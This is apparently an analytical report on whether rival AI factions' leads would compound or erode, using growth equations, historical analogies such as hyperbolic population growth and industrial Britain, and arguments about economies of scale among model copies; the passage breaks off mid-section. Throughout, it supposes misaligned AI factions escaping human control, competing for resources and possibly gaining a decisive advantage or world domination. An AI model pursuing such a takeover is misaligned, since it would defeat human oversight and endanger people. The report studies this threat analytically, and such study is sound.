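# Increasing returns, compound growth and runaway leads among rival AI factions

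## What a runaway lead is and why it matters among rival AI systems

A runaway lead is one that grows because of its own size. A company with more customers can collect more data, use the data to improve its product and attract still more customers. A country with a larger economy can pay for more research and pull further ahead of its neighbours. Many other leads have closed because rivals copied the leader, hired its staff or found a different approach. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a lead in very capable AI would grow or close, and they are usually thinking of companies, or of the United States and China. The same question would arise for AI systems themselves if several of them, none loyal to humanity, came to compete for chips, electricity and influence.

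In this report, an AI faction is a set of AI systems that, together with the hardware and people it directs, pursues a common goal in rivalry with other such sets. A faction might be thousands of copies of one model spread over several data centres, or a group of different models that work together because they find it worthwhile. Its lead is how far ahead of the others it is, measured in months or as a ratio of capability or resources.

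### Playing one AI against another

The question matters in practice because of the hope that people can use misaligned AI systems, meaning ones whose goals conflict with what people want, against each other. If several such systems exist, their goals probably conflict with each other too. People could then set one to watch another, or side with the weaker against the stronger.

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that humanity would probably be safer among many superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) than under one. Suppose each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then have only a ten percent chance of sharing them, while a large population would almost certainly include some systems that did. This argument assumes that each system's chance is independent of the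 others'. Systems trained in similar ways could all go wrong together, and then having many of them would help little. The argument also doesn't apply if no faction is loyal to humanity. That leaves the paper's other argument, that humans might keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a long war among AI systems could kill people as bystanders.

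*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, takes the opposite view of coalitions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) The essay compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe and understand each other better. Each uses the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip in other negotiations, and they eventually divide the territory. Superintelligent rivals might have even better ways to reach a settlement, such as reading each other's code or jointly building a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals.

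Both sides argue from analogy, and the comparisons with a small state and a colonised tribe support different conclusions. Whichever analogy is better, humans can hope to play rival AI factions off against each other only if at least two factions can seriously hurt each other. Once a single faction can defeat all the others combined, it has little reason to compete for human help.

### Balancing and decisive strategic advantage

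Weaker parties balance against the strongest by combining, or by building up their own strength, to keep it from dominating. Their balancing has to keep pace with its growth. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recall that students of international relations since Thucydides have treated uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power as a cause of war. They warn that a state with superintelligence might end the present anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, and put itself at the top of a hierarchy. A superintelligence that escaped human control might take that place instead.

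The usual name for the point at which balancing fails is decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defined it as a project's superiority in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He notes that a project with this advantage might or might not suppress its competitors and form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Even if it does not, rivalry no longer protects those who relied on it, because only the leader's own goals restrain the leader.

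No fixed ratio of size marks this point. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, observes that where attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial skill, such as making biological weapons, could be enough. The attacker would still have to be able to rebuild afterwards, so an AI that depends on human-run power plants would gain little by killing their operators. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than its rival needs to catch up and then prepare a defence. So a modest economic lead could become decisive quite suddenly, and a very large one might never do so if defence takes few resources.

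Economists have a related concept that describes a process rather than a threshold. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses its title phrase for a regime in which economic feedback makes an early lead widen by itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. This is an economic runaway lead. It could give the leader the means to dominate, but it could also leave a poorer rival with enough weapons to deter an attack.

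### When a gap stays in proportion and when it widens

Anything that grows at a constant percentage rate always takes the same time to double. This is exponential growth, and economies have roughly followed it in recent history. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), countries have doubled their output about every 30 years.

Suppose a faction with 100 units of resources faces one with 80, and both double every year. After three years they have 800 and 640. The gap has grown from 20 units to 160, but the larger faction is still 1.25 times the size of the smaller. If the outcome of a contest depends on the ratio of their resources, the smaller faction is no worse off than before. Forethought gives the example of American output, which stays about eight times British output as long as both countries grow at the same steady rate.

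Unequal doubling times change the ratio between factions. If one faction doubles every 12 months and the other every 14, after seven years the faster has doubled seven times and the slower six, so the ratio of the faster to the slower has doubled. This is not a runaway lead, because the ratio would have grown just as much if the faster faction had started behind.

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises over time. The standard example is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate rises in proportion to size. Suppose the same two factions grow this way and differ only in starting size, 100 and 80. If the larger starts out growing at 10 percent a year, the smaller starts out at 8 percent. After five years they stand at 200 and about 133, a ratio of 1.5, and after nine years at 1,000 and about 286, a ratio of 3.5.

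That result holds only if each faction's growth rate depends on its own size. If factions trade or share what they learn, their growth rates depend on the size of the whole group, and they speed up together. Forethought applies this to the United States, which has about a quarter of world output. If the United States entered a period of superexponential growth with that share and stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a larger trading bloc and outgrow it.

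How large an advantage a lead of a given number of months gives also depends on the doubling time. A faction six months ahead of its rival has about 1.4 times the rival's resources if resources double every year, and 64 times if they double every month.

### The intelligence explosion

Much of the case for superexponential growth in AI goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the broader term "recursive self-improvement" for any loop of this kind, including those in which people still do almost all the work and those that soon fizzle out. Whether a loop explodes depends on whether each improvement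 makes the next one easier or harder to find. Ord thinks even an explosive loop would reach some limit, though perhaps only after capabilities had risen by many orders of magnitude. Ord also expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Forethought describes a broader economic loop. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output directly into more labour, which produces more output. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth by much.

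### Do leads compound or erode?

Sceptics of runaway leads treat advanced AI as another general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity. As Sytsma describes their position, rivals invest and imitate, so the leader's advantage fades, and the main uncertainty is how fast. Kokotajlo (2019) sets out a fuller version in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* in order to argue against it. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and a single project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Trade and theft spread each project's discoveries, and coalitions form against the leader. Rendall and colleagues report further doubts among security scholars, who suggest that countermeasures might defeat even weapons designed by a superintelligence, and that espionage might make any advantage short-lived.

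People who expect leads to compound accept that followers copy. Bostrom calls imitation a headwind for the leader, but he doubts that it keeps getting stronger as the gap grows. A racing cyclist is sheltered from the wind close behind the front rider but loses that shelter by dropping too far back. Likewise, a follower with much weaker hardware and understanding may be unable to use the leader's discoveries even when it can see them, and a leader far enough ahead might stop its discoveries from leaking or sabotage its competitors. If that is right, catching up is easiest while the gap is small and may become impossible later. The cycling analogy illustrates this possibility but gives no way to estimate how large the gap in AI would have to be.

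Either expectation could be right, depending on the conditions. Sytsma simulated two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. Copying and slow investment closed the gap in some runs, while a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance in others. Forethought argues that a leading country could outgrow all others, but considers copying the most convincing objection. It tentatively concludes that the leader would probably succeed only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

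### Four quantities that settle the matter

Whether a lead compounds or erodes depends on returns to scale, the reinvestment rate, spillover and catch-up, and physical limits.

Returns to scale describe how output changes when a faction doubles all its inputs. If output more than doubles, the faction has increasing returns. The larger it is, the more it gets from each chip, so size alone makes it grow faster than smaller rivals that save at the same rate. If output exactly doubles, returns are constant and size gives no advantage. If output less than doubles, returns are decreasing and size is a disadvantage, as in a human organisation where each new layer of management slows down the rest.

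A faction's reinvestment rate is the share of its output that it uses to grow. Two factions might start at equal size, with each unit they reinvest adding half a unit to yearly output. If one reinvests 80 percent of its output, it grows by 40 percent a year. If the other reinvests 40 percent and spends the rest on whatever it values now, it grows by 20 percent a year. After ten years, the first faction is 4.7 times as large as the second.

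Spillover and catch-up work against these forces. Spillover is the part of one faction's advance that raises the productivity of others. The catch-up rate is the speed at which a follower closes a gap by copying while the leader makes no new push. Publication, trade and theft all produce spillover. AI adds another channel, distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, so a faction that sells access to its best system also supplies its rivals with training data. A lead runs away only if feedback widens the gap faster than copying closes it. For example, if feedback alone would widen a gap by 30 percent a year, the gap shrinks when copying removes 40 percent of it each year but grows when copying removes only 20 percent.

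Physical limits include the supply of chips, electricity and raw materials, and the time it takes to build factories. A leader short of chips has to wait for them however good its designs are, and its followers can use the time to copy. But scarcity can also help the leader. Sytsma points out that if the leader's profits pay for new hardware faster than its rivals can invest, the shortage becomes a barrier against them. If technology has an ultimate ceiling, followers would eventually catch up, unless the leader had already used its lead to take something they could not get back. Forethought's example is a country that claims most of the solar system's resources while it is briefly far ahead.

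Most of the evidence on all four quantities concerns countries and companies. Nobody has observed AI factions competing for the world's resources, and forward-looking models mostly leave them out. Sytsma's model, for example, has two economic blocs and assumes that people stay in control of their AI. Findings about countries and companies apply most reliably to AI factions when they rest on arithmetic or on how long a power plant takes to build, since neither depends on the owner. They apply least reliably when they rest on the habits of human institutions, because an AI faction can copy its members and may have no disgruntled employees to carry its secrets to a rival.

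## How the form of growth decides whether a lead widens

A small lead can shrink, hold steady or explode, depending on how a faction's growth responds to its size. One equation covers all three outcomes:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is a faction's resources and dx/dt is the amount it adds per unit of time. The constant k combines the share of output the faction reinvests with what each reinvested unit yields. The exponent p measures returns to scale, because doubling x multiplies dx/dt by 2^p. Returns are decreasing when p is below 1, constant when p is 1 and increasing when p is above 1.

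### Three exponents

Suppose two factions start with 1.1 and 1.0 units of resources, and k is 1 for both.

If p is 0.5, a faction that starts at x₀ reaches (√x₀ + t/2)² at time t. At t = 10 the leader has 36.6 units and the follower 36.0, so their ratio has fallen from 1.1 to about 1.016. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.6 units, but it is a much smaller share of either faction's total.

If p is 1, size at time t is x₀·e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. By t = 10 both factions have grown about 22,000-fold, and the leader is still 1.1 times as large as the follower.

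If p is 2, size at time t is x₀/(1 − x₀t), which is hyperbolic growth. At t = 0.9 the leader has 110 units and the follower has 10, a ratio of 11. At about t = 0.909 the leader's denominator reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite size.

A faction of size x has a percentage growth rate of k·x^(p−1). The logarithm of the ratio of the leader's size, x₁, to the follower's, x₂, therefore changes at the rate k·(x₁^(p−1) − x₂^(p−1)). This rate is positive when p is above 1, zero when p is 1 and negative when p is below 1, so the ratio grows in the first case, stays constant in the second and shrinks in the third.

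Constant returns are therefore the exact dividing line, but a small departure from them has little effect on the ratio of leader to follower for a long time. The table gives that ratio, again starting at 1.1, after the follower has grown tenfold and a hundredfold.

| Exponent p | Ratio after the follower grows 10-fold | Ratio after the follower grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
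| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 11 | leader already infinite |

With p at 1.1, the follower would have to grow ten-billion-fold before the ratio reached 2.7. So evidence that AI factions have slightly increasing returns would not be enough to predict a runaway lead of any practical size, because the factions would probably run into some physical limit first.

For every exponent, both factions follow the same growth curve, and the follower reaches any given size a fixed time after the leader. In this example the delay is between 0.09 and 0.10 time units in all three cases. Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's grows without bound even though the delay is constant, because the faction grows by a larger and larger factor over that same length of time.

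When the factions have different values of k, constant returns eventually let the one with the higher k pull ahead without limit, whatever its starting size. When p is 2, the faction with the larger product of k and starting size wins. A faction that starts 20 percent smaller still wins if its k is more than 25 percent higher. Increasing returns therefore favour the larger faction, but a smaller one can make up for its size by reinvesting more or using its resources better, provided it does so early.

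### The same equation among self-copying molecules

Researchers who study the origin of life use this equation for molecules that copy themselves. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) takes it from Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith. The paper lists the outcomes as "survival of everybody" when p is below 1, survival of the fittest when p is 1, and "survival of the common" when p is above 1, where whichever type is already widespread tends to win.

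Most laboratory replicators have decreasing returns. They are usually short strands of genetic material that serve as templates for new copies. A new copy tends to stick to its template, and a stuck pair can't copy itself. As strands become more numerous, a larger share of them are stuck in pairs, so the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square root of the concentration. That corresponds to p = 0.5, the value in the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski's model.

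Under these conditions a better replicator gains only a limited lead. Karev and Koonin show that each type's share of the population settles in proportion to k^(1/(1−p)), which is k² when p is 0.5. A type with a 10 percent higher k ends up 21 percent more common than its rival, and its lead then stops growing. The shares settle at the same values when an outflow keeps the total population constant, so decreasing returns can protect weaker types even when all types compete for a fixed total.

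Increasing returns do the opposite when the total is fixed. If p is 2, a newcomer whose k is twice the incumbent's still loses unless it starts with more than a third of the total. The incumbent takes over the newcomer's share, and this can happen without either side's size becoming infinite.

"Survival of everybody" is partly an artefact of the simple equation. When p is below 1, growth per molecule rises without bound as a type becomes rare, so no type can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, modelled the pairing and separation of strands directly. In their model, a rare type grows exponentially at a finite rate and disappears if the outflow removes it faster than it grows. Only a limited number of types can coexist.

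Kovács and colleagues also added a type whose free strands don't pair up, so it keeps growing exponentially however common it becomes. If it could establish itself, it accounted for every further increase in the total concentration, while the concentrations of the other types stayed the same. It could become far more abundant than types that copied themselves faster. In a changing environment, the others could then die out by chance.

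Molecules don't plan, trade or form alliances, so the comparison with AI factions applies only to the arithmetic of growth. Decreasing returns keep rivals close only while they apply to every rival. If one faction escapes the shared bottleneck, that may be enough to end the balance.

### Has anything ever grown hyperbolically?

For a while, human population growth was approximately hyperbolic. Crowding usually slows a population's growth, but von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that people might be an exception because they communicate and can combine their efforts against nature. Larger numbers might then raise growth per head. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that growth per head rose almost in proportion to population, which corresponds to an exponent p of about 2. Their curve reached infinity in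 late 2026, give or take five and a half years.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) supplied an economic mechanism. Inventing something costs the same however many people later use it. If each person has the same chance of a useful invention, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. For most of history, better technology meant more food and so more people, who invented more. Kremer's statistical estimates correspond to an exponent between about 1.9 and 2.4, though he advises treating them with caution.

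Both results describe humanity as a whole, whose members learned from each other. For a lead to run away, separate groups must each accelerate according to their own size. Kremer found a rough test of this at the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. Population density followed the same order, with 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. Tasmania's density was similar to mainland Australia's, but Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

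If size had no effect, the four inhabited regions would still have had a one-in-24 chance of falling in this order. The test is also weak because the regions differed in soil and climate, and the seas cut them off at different dates. When Kremer fitted the model to the Old World, it predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate. It more accurately predicted that Australia and Tasmania would hardly have grown denser in more than eleven thousand years. Under hyperbolic growth, small populations can stay close in size for a very long time while a large one quickly pulls ahead.

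### Could one country outgrow the world?

Forethought applies the hyperbolic equation to countries after AGI. In one example, the leader's economy starts out 50 percent larger than a rival's, which is a lead of 14 years at today's growth of about 3 percent a year. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader remains 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the rival's. Forethought considers it plausible that labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

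Trade weakens the argument because the unit that grows becomes the trading bloc rather than the country. Suppose the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, cut itself off while the other countries traded among themselves, with p equal to 2 on both sides. By the time the rest of the world had grown tenfold, the American share of world output would have fallen below 5 percent.

To outgrow the rest of the world combined, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought adds that a country above this threshold could refuse any deal that threatened its lead, because it would still win without trade. A country with a quarter of world output would have little power to demand terms that increase its share, because without trade that share would shrink towards zero. A bloc could reach the threshold more easily. By Forethought's count, the United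 States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already make up slightly more than half of the world economy.

Among AI factions, the one-half rule holds only if the leader's rivals pool their resources. For example, a leader might start with 40 percent of the total and three rivals with 20 percent each, all growing hyperbolically. If the rivals pool everything, they outgrow the leader. If mistrust keeps them from pooling, the leader holds about 90 percent of the total by the time it has grown 25-fold.

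Breaking off trade would also reduce output, since no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on steps spread across many countries. Forethought imagines a break that cuts everyone's output to a third and leaves a leader with most of what remains. It argues that the leader might accept this, because an economy that doubles every year would soon recover. But it seems quite possible that the leader would lose a larger share of its output than the rest, since one country makes fewer of the necessary goods than all the others together. If a leader with 55 percent of total output fell to a third of its former size while the rest fell only to half, the rest would produce 22.5 percent of the original total and the leader 18.3 percent. Forethought thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one.

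A winning coalition can also split. If 51 out of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The problem would apply fully to an alliance of AI factions with different goals, but less to a faction made up of copies of one model, if the copies really share a goal.

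### Testing the comparison with industrial Britain

Forethought argues that a single country could come to produce more than half of world output, citing Britain, whose share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. The same multiple would raise American output from a third of the rest of the world's to eight thirds, or about 70 percent of the world total.

Much of the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output came before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* puts that share at 1.1 percent in 1500, 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9.1 percent in 1870. Between 1700 and 1870, British output grew by a factor of about 3.4 relative to everyone else's. The same relative growth from today's level would give the United States 53 percent of world output. The factor for 1820 to 1870 alone is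 1.8, which would give it 38 percent.

Manufacturing data support the comparison better. According to the table in Macmillan's textbook *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold, from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 22.9 percent in 1880. A leader in AI might gain a similar share of the industries that matter most for further growth.

Even so, Britain never came near half of either total. Its share of manufacturing had fallen to 18.5 percent by 1900, when the United States had 23.6 percent. Britain also started from a very small share, which is much easier to multiply than a large one. Its history shows that a technological lead can multiply a country's share several times over within a century or two, but it gives no example of a country passing the threshold that Forethought's argument requires.

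### A toy model of spillover and catch-up

Trade and isolation are two ends of a range, and rivals usually learn something from each other even when they would rather not. A toy model can show what partial sharing does. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let each faction's percentage growth rate depend on its own size plus a fraction θ (theta) of its rival's:

growth rate of faction 1 = k·(x₁ + θ·x₂)

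growth rate of faction 2 = k·(x₂ + θ·x₁)

When θ is 0, the factions learn nothing from each other and p is effectively 2. When θ is 1, each benefits from the other's resources as much as from its own. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the rate at which the logarithm of their ratio changes:

k·(1 − θ)·(x₁ − x₂)

With full sharing this is zero, so the ratio stays constant. A leader that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead, because sharing every discovery equally speeds up the leader as much as the follower.

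Partial sharing greatly delays divergence. If the factions again start at 1.1 and 1.0, with θ at 0.5, the ratio is only 1.23 by the time the follower has grown tenfold, compared with 11 when they share nothing. The ratio is 1.6 after hundredfold growth and 2.9 after thousandfold growth.

For the gap to close, followers need an advantage the leader lacks, such as the ability to copy what the leader had to discover. The model can include this as a catch-up term, c·ln(x₁/x₂), which reduces the growth of the log ratio and becomes stronger as the gap widens. If c is 0.2 per year, copying alone would halve the log gap about every three and a half years. RAND's simulation of two rival blocs also has copying work against feedback, but it uses many more variables.

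When the factions are nearly equal, x₁ − x₂ is approximately x·ln(x₁/x₂), where x is their common size. Feedback and catch-up are then both proportional to the log gap, and the lead grows whenever

k·(1 − θ)·x > c

The left side rises as the factions grow, and c stays the same. A fixed catch-up rate may therefore narrow the gap for years before the gap starts to widen.

How soon the lead starts to widen depends heavily on spillover. Near parity, each faction grows at a rate g equal to k·(1 + θ)·x, so the lead widens when g·(1 − θ)/(1 + θ) > c. If c is 0.2 and there is no spillover (θ = 0), this happens once both factions grow faster than 20 percent a year. If θ is 0.5, they must grow faster than 60 percent a year.

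Suppose one faction is 1 percent ahead and both initially grow at 10 percent a year. With no sharing, the lead shrinks to about 0.74 percent over five years, then widens, and is back at 1 percent when the factions have grown about fivefold. With θ at 0.5, it shrinks for more than eight years, to about 0.34 percent, and returns to 1 percent only after they have grown roughly 400-fold. By then they would be doubling about every six days. The lead would eventually exceed its starting size in both cases, but in the second the factions would have to sustain a speed of growth that may never be possible.

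The assumption that c is fixed may be wrong. If followers also have capable AI, they might copy faster as everything else speeds up. If c rises in step with growth, both sides of the condition rise together, and the lead may never begin to widen. But if copying depends on people inspecting products and rebuilding factories, c could stay near its present value while growth accelerates.

Kremer is more optimistic about spillover, at least for the past. He writes that larger countries need not advance faster as long as technology can spread between countries, even after a very long delay. Belgium is richer than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because it can make good use of inventions from elsewhere. That reasoning fits a world that grew by a few percent a year at most, where a follower 20 years behind lost little. If output doubled every year, the same delay would leave the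 follower's output about a million times smaller than the leader's.

### Why hyperbolic growth has to stop

Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The calculation was serious, but they chose the exact day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that their equation gave fairly accurate projections into the 1980s and began to fail around 1993. On the predicted day, there were somewhat more than eight billion people, many of them in countries worried about having too few children.

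In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted one divided by world population against time. Hyperbolic growth appears on this graph as a straight line that falls to zero at the date when population would become infinite. From about 1800 until 2000, the data follow a nearly straight line towards zero in 2030, then bend away from it. Before about 1700, population had followed a slower growth curve. So even the best-known case of hyperbolic growth lasted about three centuries, and it had to end because no population can be infinite.

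The trend ended because people chose to have fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space. Von Foerster had not allowed for that choice, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. In the equation's terms, humanity's reinvestment rate fell. AI factions might not make a similar choice, and the limit on their growth might have to come from energy, materials or technology.

The effect of a limit on a lead depends on whether the factions share the limit. Suppose each has a separate ceiling of 100 units, and its growth tapers off toward that ceiling. If the factions start at 1.1 and 1.0 with p at 2, the ratio of their sizes climbs to about 5.8, then falls back to 1 as the follower reaches its own ceiling. If both instead draw on one fixed total, the follower does not catch up, because the leader keeps growing at its expense until the follower has almost nothing left to grow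 with.

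## Why a larger AI faction might be more productive per unit of resources

Building an exact copy of a factory doubles both inputs and output, which corresponds to p = 1. For p to be higher, a faction has to get more work out of each chip as it acquires more chips. One reason to expect this, specific to AI, is that developers train a model once, however many copies of it they run.

### Train once, run many copies

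Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, derive increasing returns from two assumptions. Twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much output. Developers can also trade computing power for training against computing power for running the model. If they spend ten times as much on training, the better model does the same work with 10^c times less computation. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. Output is then proportional to

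I·T^c

where T is the computation that goes into training and I is the computation that goes into running the model.

Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ operations on each. If it doubles only I, output doubles. If it doubles both, it runs twice as many copies of a model that is twice as efficient, so output quadruples. If c were 0.5, doubling both would multiply output by 2.8, which is still more than the increase in inputs.

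Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine AIs that manufacture chips and reinvest everything. Their equations imply that p settles at 1.5 when c is 1, below the 2 they get by reasoning informally that training computation doubles whenever the chip stock does. Training computation builds up over time, and in a fast-growing faction most chips are too new to have added much to it. With c at 1, training computation eventually grows as the square root of the chip stock. Growth is still hyperbolic, but a small lead widens far more slowly than it would with p at 2.

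A faction can trade computation between training and running a model only within a range of a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this need not end the increasing returns, because a faction can expand both together and keep their ratio within the range. The minimum computation that each piece of work requires is a firmer limit. Any model needs at least about one operation to produce a fragment of a word. Beyond some amount of training, then, a model stops improving at a given task, and extra chips can only run more copies. Once both factions have passed that point, the leader keeps the ratio it has reached over its rival, but this source no longer increases it.

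Falling prices, which Erdil and Besiroglu set aside, can cancel the gain for a faction that sells its work. Suppose doubling its chips quadruples its output, but customers buy four times as much only at half the price. Revenue then doubles, so the faction earns no more per chip than before. If the price has to fall to a fifth of its original level, revenue drops by 20 percent. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI that sales of a new good typically rise faster than its price falls, but that eventually people have nearly all they want. A growing faction would therefore have to keep finding new kinds of work to sell.

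Falling prices do less to protect a rival that sells in the same market as the leader. If two factions sell interchangeable work, they face the same price, so the one with four times the output has four times the revenue. Falling prices slow both factions' growth, but the ratio between them still widens. Falling prices hurt the leader more than its rival only if the leader sells something distinct, whose price falls because of the leader's output alone.

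In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the industry's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Increasing returns could produce this gap, but so could better software or a shift of chips from training models to running them. A better test would compare large and small developers at the same date.

### Copies that share a goal

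Human firms have economies of scale too, yet they tend to stop growing at some size. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes this to the cost of coordinating people, which grows faster than the number of people. Much of that cost arises because people want different things. Employees pursue their own careers, so managers have to monitor them, and people with useful information may gain by hiding it. Copies of one AGI that all served the same goal could ask each other for information and get honest answers.

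Shared goals would also help industries that trade with each other. Suppose a part costs 10 to make and is worth 15 to one buyer. A monopolist that can't find out what each buyer would pay might charge 20, and a worthwhile sale would be lost. Two divisions of one AI could exchange the part at cost. Wei Dai concludes that an organisation run by copies of one AGI could grow far larger than any human company. A country that put its whole economy under one AGI might outcompete countries that refused to.

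Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but questioned parts of it in the comments. Shah had struggled in large companies because the plan was enormously complex, not because he disagreed with it, and he thought shared goals wouldn't make a plan simpler. Wei Dai answered that each division could run like a separate company, with the centre stepping in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah worried that such a firm would no longer learn from seeing competitors succeed or fail at the same task. Dai replied that separate accounts would show which divisions lost money, though Shah noted that this helps less if each division is the only one of its kind. Shah ended up more convinced that conflicting interests are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, and recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, central planning to outperform markets.

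Shah also expected competition law and voters to keep companies from growing too large. Neither would do much to limit AI factions that no government controls.

Experiments with teams of language models give some idea of the coordination problems that remain when team members have no careers to protect. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams in which a single model played every member. Performance rose with team size up to a point and then fell, while the amount of text the team had to process grew with the square of its size. In logical reasoning, one model's accuracy was about 27 percent lower in a team of eight than alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) increased a group from 10 agents to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total, but the efficiency score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent, apparently because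 agents struggled to handle one another's requests in time.

Copies of one model may also repeat each other's mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula for how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. Depending on one parameter, that number either keeps rising as the team grows or cannot exceed a fixed limit.

Good organisation reduces some of these losses. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations and found that errors tend to spread further in teams without a central checker. Teamwork also helped less when a single agent could already do the task well. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), adding agents first raised and then lowered the efficiency of each agent, and fixing which agents communicate with each other kept the overhead down.

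The results support Shah's point that communication creates overhead even when every worker is the same model, although teams of eight or twenty are tiny compared with a faction of millions of copies, and newer models may cooperate better. A faction could avoid much of that overhead by running many small teams on separate problems. This would give it constant returns, so Dai's argument mostly explains why a large faction need not be less productive per unit of resources than a small one. To be more productive, it also needs costs that it can spread over more work, such as the cost of training.

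### Learning from wider use

A faction that does more work also gathers more experience, and doing one task can make a worker better at the next. Trammell gives the example of Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who planned to explain something to him by email and then discuss it on a call. A language model might have written the email faster, but she would have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker overall to write it herself.

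People can exploit links between pieces of information only to the extent that one brain can hold them. A large AI system with a long memory might use something from a six-year-old email in a call with someone else. A faction running such a system across half the economy could draw on far more of these links than a rival running one across a tenth of it.

How much a larger faction gains from extra experience depends on what that experience contains. A model probably learns less from another million conversations of a familiar kind than it did from the first million, so a leader benefits most when it moves into new kinds of work. Trammell also doubts that research can speed up without limit as more workers join. No matter how many engineers work on an assembly line, they can improve it only so much in five minutes. He thinks part of this limit comes from slow communication between separate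 human brains, so bigger and more integrated AI systems might raise it.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where the gains go

A faction can also set its AI to work on improving AI. How much this speeds up research is an empirical question, but its effect on a lead depends on who can use the improvements. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the arguments about this between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, held on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Both thought AI could greatly accelerate growth, but Yudkowsky expected the acceleration to happen inside one project, while Hanson expected it to spread through the world economy.

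Yudkowsky assumed that intelligence depends mostly on a few deep, general insights about how to think. An AI that found one could rewrite itself, become better at finding the next, and soon outpace everyone else. He also assumed that AIs would find it hard to share such gains. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time, they form their own concepts of it, and their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. Changes to an AI's code would be even harder to transfer between different designs. AIs clever enough to overcome this barrier could already do AI research themselves, so he thought the intelligence explosion would probably have begun before they could trade improvements.

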